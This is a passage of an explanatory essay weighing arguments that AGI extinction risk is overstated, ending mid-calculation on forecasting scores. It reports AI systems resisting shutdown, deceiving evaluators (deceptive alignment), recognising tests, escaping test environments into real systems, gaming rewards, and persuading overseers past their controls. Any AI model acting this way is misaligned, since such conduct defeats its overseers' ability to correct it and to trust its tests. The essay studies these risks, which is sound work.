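# The case that AGI risk is overstated and that policy should focus on integrating AI into society

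## What do people mean when they say AGI risk is overstated?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks. For decades, some computer scientists and philosophers have warned that such systems, or their more powerful successors, could escape human control and cause human extinction. Other scholars think this fear is overstated. They argue that it rests on weak ideas about intelligence, control and power, and that governments should focus on how people use AI in work, public services and institutions. Specialists argued about this among themselves for years before a researcher's resignation from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, brought the argument to a mass audience in September 2026.

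Critics who call AGI risk overstated can mean at least four different things: that extinction is very unlikely, that it is far off, that nobody knows enough about it to act, or that the proposed remedies would do more harm than good. Someone can accept one of these claims and reject the others.

### The vocabulary

People disagree about what AGI means. One popular definition is a single system that can perform every economically valuable task. In *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object that the list of valuable tasks changes, because once machines do a task cheaply, its value falls and people shift to other work. A critic writing in Prospect in autumn 2026 describes AGI as an arbitrary collection of abilities that engineers can measure and companies can sell. To avoid this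 confusion, Narayanan and Kapoor and their main opponents settled on a stricter term, "strong AGI", in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint essay published in Asterisk in November 2025. The term means AI that learns, adapts, works alone and coordinates at least as well as top humans, but faster and more cheaply.

The usual definition of superintelligence, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is a system that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest" (quoted in Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?*, 2025).

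An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A disaster that killed ten million people and left the rest to rebuild would not be an existential catastrophe, so someone can find extinction from AI far-fetched and still worry that AI could kill millions of people.

AI might cause harm through misuse or misalignment. Misuse is harm done by people who use AI as a tool, such as a criminal who has a chatbot write phishing emails. Misalignment is when an AI system pursues something other than what its developers or users intended, which can happen without anyone wishing harm. In the standard small example, researchers trained a program on a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points. It learned to keep circling one area, hitting the same targets, and never finished the race. The argument about extinction is mostly about misalignment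 on a vastly larger scale.

### The argument for extinction risk

The argument has many versions. Stripped down, it has four premises:

1. Developers will build AI that is far more capable than people at most things that matter.
2. Such AI may pursue goals that nobody intended.
3. It could gain enough power to prevail over human opposition.
4. People may not be able to correct it in time.

The premise about capability usually relies on recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. I. J. Good described the idea in 1965, writing that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design still better machines and leave human intelligence far behind.

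The premise about goals starts from the fact that developers train modern AI on data instead of writing out its behaviour line by line. A company can write a document of rules and train a model to follow them, but, as AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* stresses, the company cannot check whether the model has absorbed the rules or only appears to follow them.

Bostrom's paper clip story is the usual illustration of the premise about power. Suppose someone gives a superintelligent system the single goal of making paper clips. More resources mean more paper clips, so it takes resources away from other uses. When people try to switch it off, it has a reason to resist, because being off would mean fewer paper clips. It probably wins, since it is much smarter than they are. The goal is deliberately trivial. Survival and control over one's surroundings help with almost any goal, so the system needs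 no malice to seek both. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil reviewed the assumptions behind this literature and found the same figure at its centre, a power-seeking intelligence that seizes critical infrastructure, or humanity itself.

The premise about correction looks the weakest, since people generally test machines before they trust them. Opponents of Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a system could behave well during evaluation and differently once it has enough power, which is called deceptive alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that leading models have already shown some deception, and they regard it as an important engineering problem. Their opponents expect a superintelligent system to defeat any test that people could devise.

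The argument depends on all four premises. If a reader gives each one a 50 percent chance, assuming the ones before it hold, the probability that all four are true is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6 percent. A critic can therefore bring the total close to zero by showing that any one premise is very unlikely. But even 6 percent would be an extraordinary risk for a whole species to run, so a person can be worried by the argument without being nearly certain of its conclusion.

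Narayanan and Kapoor reduce the argument for AGI risk to two steps, from capability to power and from power to loss of control. They accept that capability is likely to keep rising indefinitely, but deny that power must follow. Their opponents doubt that anyone can keep a sufficiently capable system from gaining power, so they hope to get its goals right beforehand. Much of the disagreement over policy depends on which of these two steps people think they can prevent.

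### From the 2023 statement to the Coxon resignation

In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel prize for work that underlies modern AI, left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. On May 30 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, released a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories in the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) include Hinton, his fellow Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but no leader from Meta signed.

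The first rebuttal came the same day. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) focused on the phrase "global priority". They accepted that recent advances had perhaps made it more likely that some future AI would wipe out humanity. But they argued that global priorities should be the most important and urgent problems, and that historically the greatest risks have come from the people who control a technology. About a week later, the AI researcher Andrew Ng published a letter, *Existential Risk?*, in which he expressed respect for the signatories and asked for a conversation about realistic risks instead. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two colleagues, from Google and two Montreal universities, made the fullest early case in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, where they called extinction by a rogue AI extremely unlikely.

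Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance at Georgia Tech, made the objection more theoretical. The summary in the Internet Governance Project's *Did AGI write this paper* (2024) lists three linked fallacies about general intelligence in machines, the humanlike desires people attribute to them, such as self-preservation, and the power that superior calculation is supposed to bring. The subtitle of the journal version, *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), calls AGI an illusion that "distorts and distracts digital governance".

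Two essays published in April 2025 then came to represent the two sides. One was *AI 2027*, by a team led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who founded the AI Futures Project. In its scenario, a fictional American company uses AI to speed up its own AI research while racing a Chinese rival. During 2027, the American company's systems go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at all tasks. The scenario has two endings, a "race" ending in which misaligned AI wipes out humanity and a more hopeful "slowdown" ending.

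In the other essay, Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, a powerful general-purpose technology whose effects unfold over decades and stay under human control. People who hold this view are usually called skeptics, but Narayanan told Mounk in a 2026 interview, "We're not AI skeptics." He added that existential threats are a valid thing to worry about and that he is glad people study them. The AI Futures Project's reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, disputes six of the essay's theses but identifies the main disagreement as recursive self-improvement, which it predicts within two to ten years. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute take a starker position than either essay.

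On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic and the industry. He was 27 and had spent three years in research there and at OpenAI. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*). *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure they are under, not fake, and said private firms should not make such a decision alone. Coxon, who had been at Anthropic for four months, told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that he had not seen it compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared what racing would do later. He also said that models now routinely recognise when researchers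 are testing them, which bears on the premise about correction. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him and put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 percent.

Little of this was new. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, counts at least four comparable warnings since 2023. Jan Leike's very similar resignation post from OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, while Coxon's passed 100 million within days and politicians in Washington and London responded almost at once. By the time Coxon posted, OpenAI and Anthropic had each disclosed over the summer that their models broke out of test environments and got into real computer systems, and voters had turned against new data centres. Lichtenberg also raises the possibility of an "availability cascade", in which a belief comes to seem more plausible because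 people keep repeating it. Cascades can spread true warnings as easily as false ones, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence for or against the warning.

According to Prospect, Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington and a critic of the AI industry, argued that news coverage created a false picture of who counts as an expert. In her view, journalists listened with awe to industry insiders, both optimists and pessimists, and either ignored the industry's critics or labelled them "sceptics". Some of those critics add that alarm about all-powerful machines benefits the companies that sell them.

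### Four complaints, four targets

Critics who think extinction is very unlikely may dispute any of the premises. Mueller disputes that machines can have general intelligence or humanlike goals at all. Richards and colleagues grant superintelligence for the sake of argument and dispute the premises about power and correction. They point out that AI depends on people for electricity, chips, mines and cables, so a superintelligent system would have reason to keep humanity alive, much as humans need the plants that make oxygen. It could do without people only in a fully automated economy, and each step towards one would give people a chance to notice and intervene. On goals, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a robot told to fetch paper clips as quickly as possible might steal them if it took the order literally, but its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted such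 a system with something important.

Both arguments have a weakness. AI's dependence on humans protects them only while it lasts, and Richards and colleagues concede that a superintelligent AI might decide to kill everyone in a fully automated economy. Part of their case that extinction is unlikely therefore supports only the claim that it won't happen soon. The screening that Narayanan and Kapoor describe catches systems that fail openly, but it works less well against a system that behaves well until it has power.

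People who say the danger is distant leave the premises of the risk argument unchallenged. They only expect very capable AI to arrive later, which allows more time for correction. Brookings took this position in July 2025, arguing that the problem is real and developers must eventually solve it, but that more urgent harms should come first. Such claims become outdated. The Brookings commentary relied on there being no evidence that AI agents were close to doing AI research even at the level of an ordinary technician. By 2026, Narayanan was telling Mounk that AI already writes most code. The *AI 2027* team has moved its own dates in both directions. In late 2025, its members' median forecasts for strong AGI had slipped to between 2030 and 2035. Then the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder", an AI that a leading company would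 rather keep than all its human software engineers, from late 2029 to mid-2028. When Narayanan and Kapoor speak of decades, they mean the time an economy takes to absorb AI, and that claim could hold even if progress in the laboratory were very fast.

Others decline to judge the premises. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, by which they mean that the real risk may be zero and that research can help find out. They compare it to the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers put the chance that YR4 would hit the Earth in 2032 at about 2 percent, but the true odds were already either zero or one, and further measurement settled the matter. By contrast, more observation now would not do much to settle a 10 percent chance of nuclear war in the next decade. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore make reducing uncertainty a policy goal in its own right. The AI Futures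 Project rejects the move from "speculative" to "low priority", and the asteroid example gives that objection some support, since a 2 percent chance of impact is a reason to measure quickly.

The complaint about remedies is an objection to an unstated step from "the risk is real" to "governments should limit who can build powerful AI", not to any of the four premises. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that such limits, which they call nonproliferation, would concentrate the technology in fewer hands and so worsen the dangers they take most seriously, which come from people using AI for their own ends. Richards and colleagues worry that restricting the open release of models would hamper transparency and protect monopolies. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that although wide access to AI helps a society withstand ordinary harms, it could also result in a superintelligence that nobody controls.

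People combine these positions in different ways. Brookings considers the danger distant but not imaginary. Richards and colleagues think extinction is extremely unlikely but still want some research on it to continue. By Coxon's account, researchers inside the AI companies see the hazards clearly but carry on because they believe a competitor would move faster if they stopped. They think the danger is serious and near, but they object to at least one remedy, a one-sided halt.

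Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view would be wrong if someone built and deployed strong AGI within the next decade. In the joint essay in Asterisk, they agree that "things would not be normal at all" in that case. They doubt it will happen, because they think such a system would have to learn through contact with the real world, and that this would be slow.

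## Is there a ceiling on machine intelligence?

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's capability to keep rising, and they base their case on what happens afterwards. Other critics dispute the premise about capability, arguing that general intelligence in a machine is a confused idea, or that physics or mathematics will stop anyone from building it. If any of them is right, the argument for extinction risk fails at its first step.

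A ceiling on machine intelligence would weaken the argument for AGI risk only if it were close to the human level. A limit a million times above human ability would make no difference. The limit would also have to apply to machines without ruling out human intelligence, since human brains already do whatever that intelligence requires.

### Is "general intelligence" a coherent idea?

Mueller holds that the idea of "general" intelligence in a machine is incoherent, and has called AGI "a meaningless concept, an emperor with no clothes". *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) quotes him and lists eight things that machine-learning researchers have meant by generality, including the number of tasks a system performs, how it copes with data it never saw in training, and whether its performance surprises people. A system can do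 well on one of these and badly on another. The paper recommends that the field choose specific goals instead of AGI, partly because a vague target makes claims about AI hard to refute.

That is a good reason to distrust a company that announces AGI by its own definition, but a poor reason to think AGI cannot exist. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues themselves compare AGI with privacy and fairness, whose meanings people also dispute, and nobody concludes from those disputes that privacy does not exist. The working definition of strong AGI in the Asterisk essay avoids much of the problem because it names particular abilities and sets top humans as the standard. People could still disagree about whether a given system qualified, but they would mostly be arguing about evidence.

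Mueller has a better argument about training. Following Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, he argues that a machine can train itself only where it has a clear criterion of success, and that open-ended tasks lack one. The program AlphaZero could teach itself chess by playing against itself because the rules determine who has won, but no rule determines whether a foreign policy was wise. For such tasks developers use substitutes, such as ratings from people or from another model, which are unreliable. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, cite research in which models acting as judges favoured longer answers and gave credit for citations and formatting whether or not the content was correct. The program that circled for points in the boat race had the same problem on a smaller scale.

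But people also learn diplomacy without a clear criterion of success, so the lack of one cannot make such skills unlearnable. Wiener's point implies that progress will be uneven, with machines far ahead of people where answers are easy to check and less dependable elsewhere. That prediction has held up rather well.

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, denies that intelligence is a single quantity that engineers can increase. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that nobody can measure intelligence on a single scale, least of all across species, and they add that it is the wrong thing to measure. They think power is what matters, and define it as the ability to modify one's environment. People have become vastly more powerful over the past few thousand years by building tools, with much the same brains, and Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as another such tool.

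The AI Futures Project responds with a parody. *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel et al., 2017) uses the standard objections to superintelligence to argue that no machine could ever be larger than a human. The paper objects that size has no single definition, since a snake 40 feet long and six inches wide is larger than a person by one measure and smaller by another, and a hot-air balloon seems to have negative size if the measure is weight. It also argues that a person standing on a train is larger than the train, so perhaps machines only ever add to human size. Despite these objections, a jumbo jet is larger than a person. The AI Futures Project argues that, similarly, there may be no answer to whether Mozart was cleverer than Einstein, but Mozart was certainly cleverer than a tree shrew, and anyone who refused to say so would make bad predictions about Mozart and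 the shrew.

The parody shows that "no machine can be far above us" does not follow from "there is no single scale". It is less effective against Mitchell, because a jumbo jet exceeds a person on nearly every measure of size, while whether future AI will exceed people on nearly every measure of ability is in dispute. A pocket calculator has been superhuman at arithmetic for half a century without getting better at anything else. The parody also doesn't address the point about power, because how much physical power superior intelligence would bring is a separate question.

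Some dangers don't depend on generality. Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* points out that someone with the expertise and intention to make a new biological weapon needs only a model that is strong in biology. AI progress so far has been uneven, with models superhuman in some areas and well behind people in others, so the first society-wide disasters could come from a system that is brilliant at one dangerous thing and mediocre at the rest. Transformer grants that loss of control does depend on AGI. Arguments about generality therefore don't weaken the case for worrying about misuse, but they remain relevant to extinction through misalignment.

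### What physics allows

Mueller also appeals to physical limits. Computation takes energy and matter, so a machine's intelligence cannot grow forever. Three results put numbers on this.

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin), *T* is the temperature in kelvin and ln 2 is about 0.693. At a room temperature of 300 kelvin, this minimum is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

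Hans Bremermann calculated from quantum mechanics and the equivalence of mass and energy that a kilogram of matter can process at most about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second. Jacob Bekenstein derived a limit on how much information a region can hold, based on its size and energy. For a sphere with the mass and volume of a human brain, the limit is about 2.5 × 10⁴² bits.

Landauer's limit is the tightest of these in practice. The comparison below uses round figures. The brain's rate assumes about 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between nerve cells, each passing up to ten signals a second. This is a high estimate, and a lower one would put the brain further from the limit.

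| | Power | Operations per second | Energy per operation | Multiple of Landauer's minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human brain | 20 watts | 10¹⁵ synaptic signals | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules | 7 million |
| Nvidia B200 chip | 1,000 watts | 2 × 10¹⁵ operations on 16-bit numbers | 5 × 10⁻¹³ joules | 170 million |

These multiples somewhat overstate the room for improvement, because one operation on 16-bit numbers erases many bits. If it erased a thousand, the chip would still use 170,000 times the minimum energy. The brain shows that physics permits human intelligence on 20 watts, and Landauer's formula doesn't prevent a machine from using more power. A data centre that draws a gigawatt uses as much power as 50 million brains. Landauer's limit also applies only to erasing information, so a computer that could run its steps in reverse would in principle avoid much of that minimum energy use.

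Bremermann's and Bekenstein's limits are even more remote. The brain's 10¹⁵ signals a second are about 35 orders of magnitude below Bremermann's limit for an object of its mass. If each synapse stores a few bits, the brain's memory is about 27 orders of magnitude below Bekenstein's limit.

Mueller is right that intelligence cannot grow without end. But the argument for extinction risk depends only on a machine well above the human level, and these physical limits are far above that level. The cost of electricity and chips matters far sooner, but it affects how fast AI improves and who can afford it rather than setting a ceiling. The AI Futures Project compares placing the limit at the best human performance to seeing the fastest runner reach 25 miles an hour and concluding that this must be the speed of light. Narayanan and Kapoor make a narrower claim, that unpredictable events keep AI near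 the human level in a few fields such as forecasting, and physics does not settle whether they are right.

### A proof that learning to be human is intractable

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) makes the most ambitious argument from mathematics. It claims to have formally proved that nobody can create human-like or human-level cognition by machine learning in a realistic amount of time, because the search for the right program takes too long. The paper accepts that thinking is a form of computation, so its argument doesn't depend on a soul or anything else that a computer lacks.

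"Too long" here means longer than polynomial time. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some polynomial-time algorithm solves it, and intractable if none does. An algorithm that needs 2ⁿ steps, which grows faster than any fixed power of *n*, takes about a thousand steps when *n* is 10 and about 10³⁰ when *n* is 100.

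The proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has every advantage. Ingenia's data contain no errors and no bias. Any method of machine learning is available at no cost, including methods that nobody has invented yet, and a program of the required kind certainly exists. Ingenia draws examples from a distribution *D* that pairs situations with the ways humans behave in them. Each situation *s* is a string of *n* bits, *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and *B*ₛ is the smaller set of behaviours that a human might show in *s*. The task is to find a program *A*, below some maximum size, for which

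Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ| / |*B*| + ε(*n*).

If 5 of 100 possible behaviours were human-like, a program that chose at random would succeed 5 percent of the time. Ingenia's program has to beat 5 percent by a margin ε, which may shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of *n*. Ingenia needs only a small chance of finding such a program. The claim is that nobody can meet even this extremely low standard of human likeness.

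The proof is by contradiction and uses a problem that van Rooij and colleagues call Perfect-vs-Chance. A solver receives strings of bits, each labeled 0 or 1, and is guaranteed that either some short, efficient program predicts every label or no short program does appreciably better than a coin toss. The solver must determine which is true. This problem is intractable by a result in Hirahara's *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* (2022).

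Suppose Ingenia had a fast learning method. Someone could run it on the Perfect-vs-Chance examples, treating each string as a situation and each label as a behaviour, and then test the resulting program on fresh examples. The labels must be predictable if the program beats a coin toss, and they almost certainly aren't if many runs all fail. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which contradicts Hirahara's result, so the fast method cannot exist.

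Van Rooij and colleagues argue from this that any AI built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy". They say it will behave unlike a human in exponentially many situations, however impressive it looks, and that anyone who finds it human-like has not tested it hard enough.

### Guerzhoy's objection

The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy identified a gap in the reduction within weeks. He points out in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) that *D* is the distribution of human behaviour in the story about Dr. Ingenia, but in the proof it can be any distribution that a computer can sample from efficiently. The contradiction arises only if Ingenia's method works on every such distribution, including ones that no human ever produced, while an engineer who wants to imitate people only needs a method that works on human behaviour.

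Human behaviour is highly structured. Chess moves obey the rules of chess, and the scenes people see have the regularities of natural images. A learning method can exploit such structure if it has the right inductive bias, meaning that its design favours the right kind of pattern. By contrast, the output of a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles data so that nobody can work backwards, has no structure that a learner could use. Computer scientists have known since the 1980s that some functions of this sort are unlearnable, and Guerzhoy reads the proof as establishing only that.

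He shows the flaw in the proof by replacing "AGI" with "recognising the images in ImageNet", a well-known collection of photographs. Every step works as well as before, so the proof would show that learning to classify those photographs is intractable, yet a neural network did it in 2012. It would also rule out learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

Guerzhoy considers a possible defence of the theorem, that humans can follow any algorithm with pencil and paper, so human behaviour includes the unlearnable cases. He replies that people have small working memories and write down their intermediate steps, and that the learning problem may become much easier if the data includes those steps. If someone deliberately removes them, the problem may be hard, but it no longer naturally describes learning from people. He does not claim to have shown the opposite, that human behaviour is learnable,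 and nobody has proved that either.

Even if the theorem were sound, it would not apply to I. J. Good's "ultraintelligent machine" either, because the theorem concerns imitation. A program passes Ingenia's test by doing what a human might do, but the best chess programs are dangerous opponents because they find moves that humans would not. Van Rooij and colleagues wrote for cognitive scientists who use AI models as stand-ins for the human mind. The difference between human-like and merely capable systems matters to those scientists, but it matters much less for the risk of losing control of a machine.

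Older results have the same limitation as the Ingenia proof. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) recounts a 1992 theorem by Blum and Rivest about a neural network with just two hidden units and one output unit. Deciding whether any setting of its weights fits a given set of examples is NP-complete, which almost all specialists take to mean intractable. Yet engineers now train networks with billions of weights every day. The theorem describes the worst case, which engineers do not have to solve.

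A later paper, *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026), sorts sceptical arguments by the kind of limit they invoke and finds that a surprising number concern learnability. These arguments hold that language models could in principle run the right program but could never find it from a feasible amount of data. The paper also argues from evolution. Physical processes on Earth produced creatures with human-level language, so if producing them were intractable, either something exponentially unlikely happened here or the usual assumptions about intractability are false. This is a difficulty for the view that the human mind is physical and yet beyond any feasible search. However, the argument does not show engineers how to produce the same result, and evolution had a whole planet and several billion years to work with.

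### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

All these hardness results rest on assumptions, and in October 2026 one of the best-known assumptions in the field turned out to be false. That could save or defeat an argument about AI, depending on which assumption the argument uses.

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Checking a completed sudoku, for example, is much faster than completing one. BPP is the class that a computer can solve in polynomial time if it can make random choices and is allowed to be wrong occasionally. Almost all specialists believe that P and NP are different and that some NP problems are outside BPP, but nobody has proved either.

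The Exponential Time Hypothesis was a stronger guess about 3-SAT, a problem in NP. A solver gets a list of conditions, each involving three yes-or-no variables, and has to decide whether some choice of values satisfies them all. Trying every combination of *n* variables takes 2ⁿ attempts. According to the hypothesis, better methods might shrink the base of that exponential, but the time required would still grow exponentially.

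One of OpenAI's models found an algorithm that does escape it, and OpenAI released the algorithm on October 26. Aaronson (2026), a theoretical computer scientist, gives the running time as roughly exp(*n*/√log *n*). Computational Complexity (2026), the blog of the theorists Lance Fortnow and William Gasarch, reported that the result came with a machine-checked proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic released a refutation of its own.

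The new algorithm is a theoretical breakthrough but a very modest speed-up. For a million variables, leaving constants aside, it divides the exponent by about 3.7, the square root of the natural logarithm of 1,000,000. The exponent falls from 1,000,000 to about 270,000, and exp(270,000) has more than 117,000 digits. This is still far from polynomial time, so P versus NP remains open.

The Ingenia proof does not use the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It assumes that NP is not contained in BPP, because Hirahara's reductions involve randomness and a learning method may use randomness too. The Blum–Rivest theorem needs only the assumption that P and NP differ. The October result refutes neither assumption, so it does not refute van Rooij and colleagues. The flaw in their proof is the one that Guerzhoy found two years earlier. Landgrebe and Smith, whose main argument comes next, rely on no complexity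 assumption.

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis weakens one step in how people use such proofs. Van Rooij and colleagues write that scaling up to situations of human complexity would "necessarily" consume astronomical resources, but this does not follow from intractability alone. Intractability means that the resources required eventually outgrow every polynomial, and growth only slightly faster than a polynomial might be manageable for any input that anyone cares about. The hypothesis was the standard way to get from "not polynomial" to "exponential", and theorists can no longer rely on it. They had built results on it for more than two decades because nobody could find a way round it, and then a machine did. This also bears on how confident we should be in P ≠ NP, which has stood for longer and has much more support, but rests on the same kind of evidence.

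### Can anyone model a system that keeps changing?

In October 2026 Landgrebe and Smith restated an argument from their book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, that AGI is mathematically impossible. Computers, they argue, execute algorithms, which implement mathematical models. Human intelligence is the product of a complex system, the living body in its natural and social surroundings, and mathematics can model such systems only partially and for limited purposes. They conclude that without an adequate model, no amount of computing power will reproduce the system's behaviour.

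The technical argument rests on a property called ergodicity. In an ergodic process, one case followed for long enough gives the same average as many cases observed together. The past of a single case is a good guide only if the process is ergodic. Landgrebe and Smith borrow an economic example from the physicist Ole Peters. A gambler's wealth is multiplied each round by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal chances. The average multiplier is 1.05, so the average wealth of a large crowd of gamblers grows by 5 percent a round. But a gambler who starts with $100 and has one win and one loss ends with 100 × 1.5 × 0.6, which is $90. Over time, almost every gambler loses an average of about 5 percent a round and goes broke, while the average for the crowd keeps rising.

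The standard guarantee in machine learning that a trained model will perform well on new data depends on a related assumption, that the new data come from the same distribution as the training data. Landgrebe and Smith argue that this never holds in human life, because conversations create new contexts, intentions shift, and the world in which people use a model differs from the one that produced its training data. If they are right, good test results don't guarantee that a model will perform well in the future.

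They also answer the objection that the brain is a physical system and a computer can in principle simulate any physical system. They reply that the claim about computers is an unproven conjecture that modern physics does not support. Even if it were true, simulating a brain would require the equations and exact starting state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, along with everything around the brain that affects it, and nobody can obtain these.

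This rules out brain simulation as a practical route to AGI, but few AI developers are trying to simulate a brain. The rest of the argument goes from "there is no guarantee" to "it is impossible", and that step needs support. People also learn from one past and act in a future that differs from it. They have no guarantee of success and often fail, yet Landgrebe and Smith count them as intelligent. To exclude machines, Landgrebe and Smith would have to show that only a system like a human body can cope without a guarantee, and the mathematics of ergodicity does not show that. They also weaken their case by conceding that language models handle most syntax correctly and are very effective in software engineering if someone reviews the output carefully.

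Landgrebe and Smith reply that such evidence is misleading because benchmarks, the standard tests on which companies report scores, are unsound. Their objection has some merit. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems on which leading models scored near 80 percent. Its staff had audited 138 problems that a strong model did not consistently solve and found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them. Models from several companies could also reproduce some of the reference solutions from memory, which means the answers had leaked into their training data. On a newer test built partly from private code, leading models at first scored about 23 percent.

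Leaked answers make a model look better than it is, but some of the flawed tests rejected correct solutions and so made models look worse. Landgrebe and Smith themselves note that the newer test was harder by design, which accounts for part of the drop. Unsound benchmarks leave a model's capability uncertain, but they are not evidence of a ceiling.

### Open problems and new proteins

AI's mathematical results in 2026 are better evidence than any benchmark, because the solution to an unsolved problem cannot be in the training data. In March, Donald Knuth, one of the founders of computer science, announced that Claude had solved an open problem he had been working on for several weeks. Willison (2026) quotes his remark that he would have to revise his "opinions about 'generative AI' one of these days".

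The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, was a much harder test. According to Scientific American, it seemed so unapproachable that most serious mathematicians would not spend time on it. In August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) described an employee asking Claude to prove it. Claude failed, but in the attempt an unreleased version improved a longstanding bound on the share of the zeta function's zeros known to satisfy the hypothesis. An AI-assisted proof of the hypothesis followed in November, so the failure reported three months earlier did not mark a ceiling.

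Complexity theory sets limits on proof, and *Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) uses them to argue that finding proofs is inherently hard. If NP differs from coNP, as is widely conjectured, then infinitely many theorems of elementary logic have no proof of feasible length in any conventional system. The events of 2026 leave these limits intact, but a proof that is too long for a machine to write is also too long for a person. Mathematicians work on theorems whose proofs are short enough to find, and machines have now found some of these proofs that people had missed for decades or longer.

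The results in biology are less dramatic, but they involve physical experiments. In November 2026 OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general-purpose models could design new proteins, a job usually done by specialised biological models. Laboratory tests found evidence of binding across five targets, though specialised models had helped supply sequences and choose candidates. About 11 percent of the designs bound their targets, according to a UA.News summary of a report in Nature. This counts against the idea that a model trained largely on text can only rearrange what people have written, because whether a protein binds does not depend on what people have written about it.

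All of these successes relied on a dependable way to check results, which is the point Mueller took from Wiener. A proof checker accepts or rejects a proof, and a laboratory test shows whether a protein binds. With such a check, a developer can train a model on millions of attempts, and a user can easily discard the failures. Nearly nine in ten of the protein designs failed, which hardly mattered because tests identified the ones that worked. The same failure rate would be catastrophic for a finance minister's or a surgeon's plans, and no quick test could pick out the good ones beforehand. Mathematics is also the one field unaffected by the changing world that Landgrebe and Smith describe, since a theorem that was true during training is still true afterwards. So the results of 2026 do not show that AI can run an organisation for a year, judge a situation unlike any before it, or know when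 it has misunderstood what people want.

This is not very reassuring, because some dangerous tasks are easy to check. For example, someone who tries to break into a computer finds out at once whether the attempt worked.

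## Can AI outdo people at forecasting and persuasion?

Takeover scenarios usually require an AI that is far better than anyone at predicting how people will react to its actions and at persuading them to help. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI can become much better than people at either. They think that chance causes most of the error in these tasks, and that skilled people have already removed most of the rest. Their argument doesn't rely on general limits of physics or computation.

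Narayanan and Kapoor predict in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They compare AI with trained people, particularly teams, and especially teams with simple automated tools, so an AI that predicted elections better than the average voter would not disprove their prediction. They admit that they have not settled how much to allow for minor human failings, such as a persuader's limited patience, and they do not attach a date to the prediction.

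They accept that machines are far better than people at chess, where speed of calculation decides the game, but they think few important tasks are like that. If they are right, AI would be much easier to control, because overseers would not face a system that can forecast better than they can or persuade them to let it past their controls.

### Error that no forecaster can remove

Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question, it is the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25.

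Suppose an event has a true chance of 70 percent, and a forecaster knows this and says so. The average score is

0.7 × (1 − 0.7)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.7)² = 0.063 + 0.147 = 0.21.

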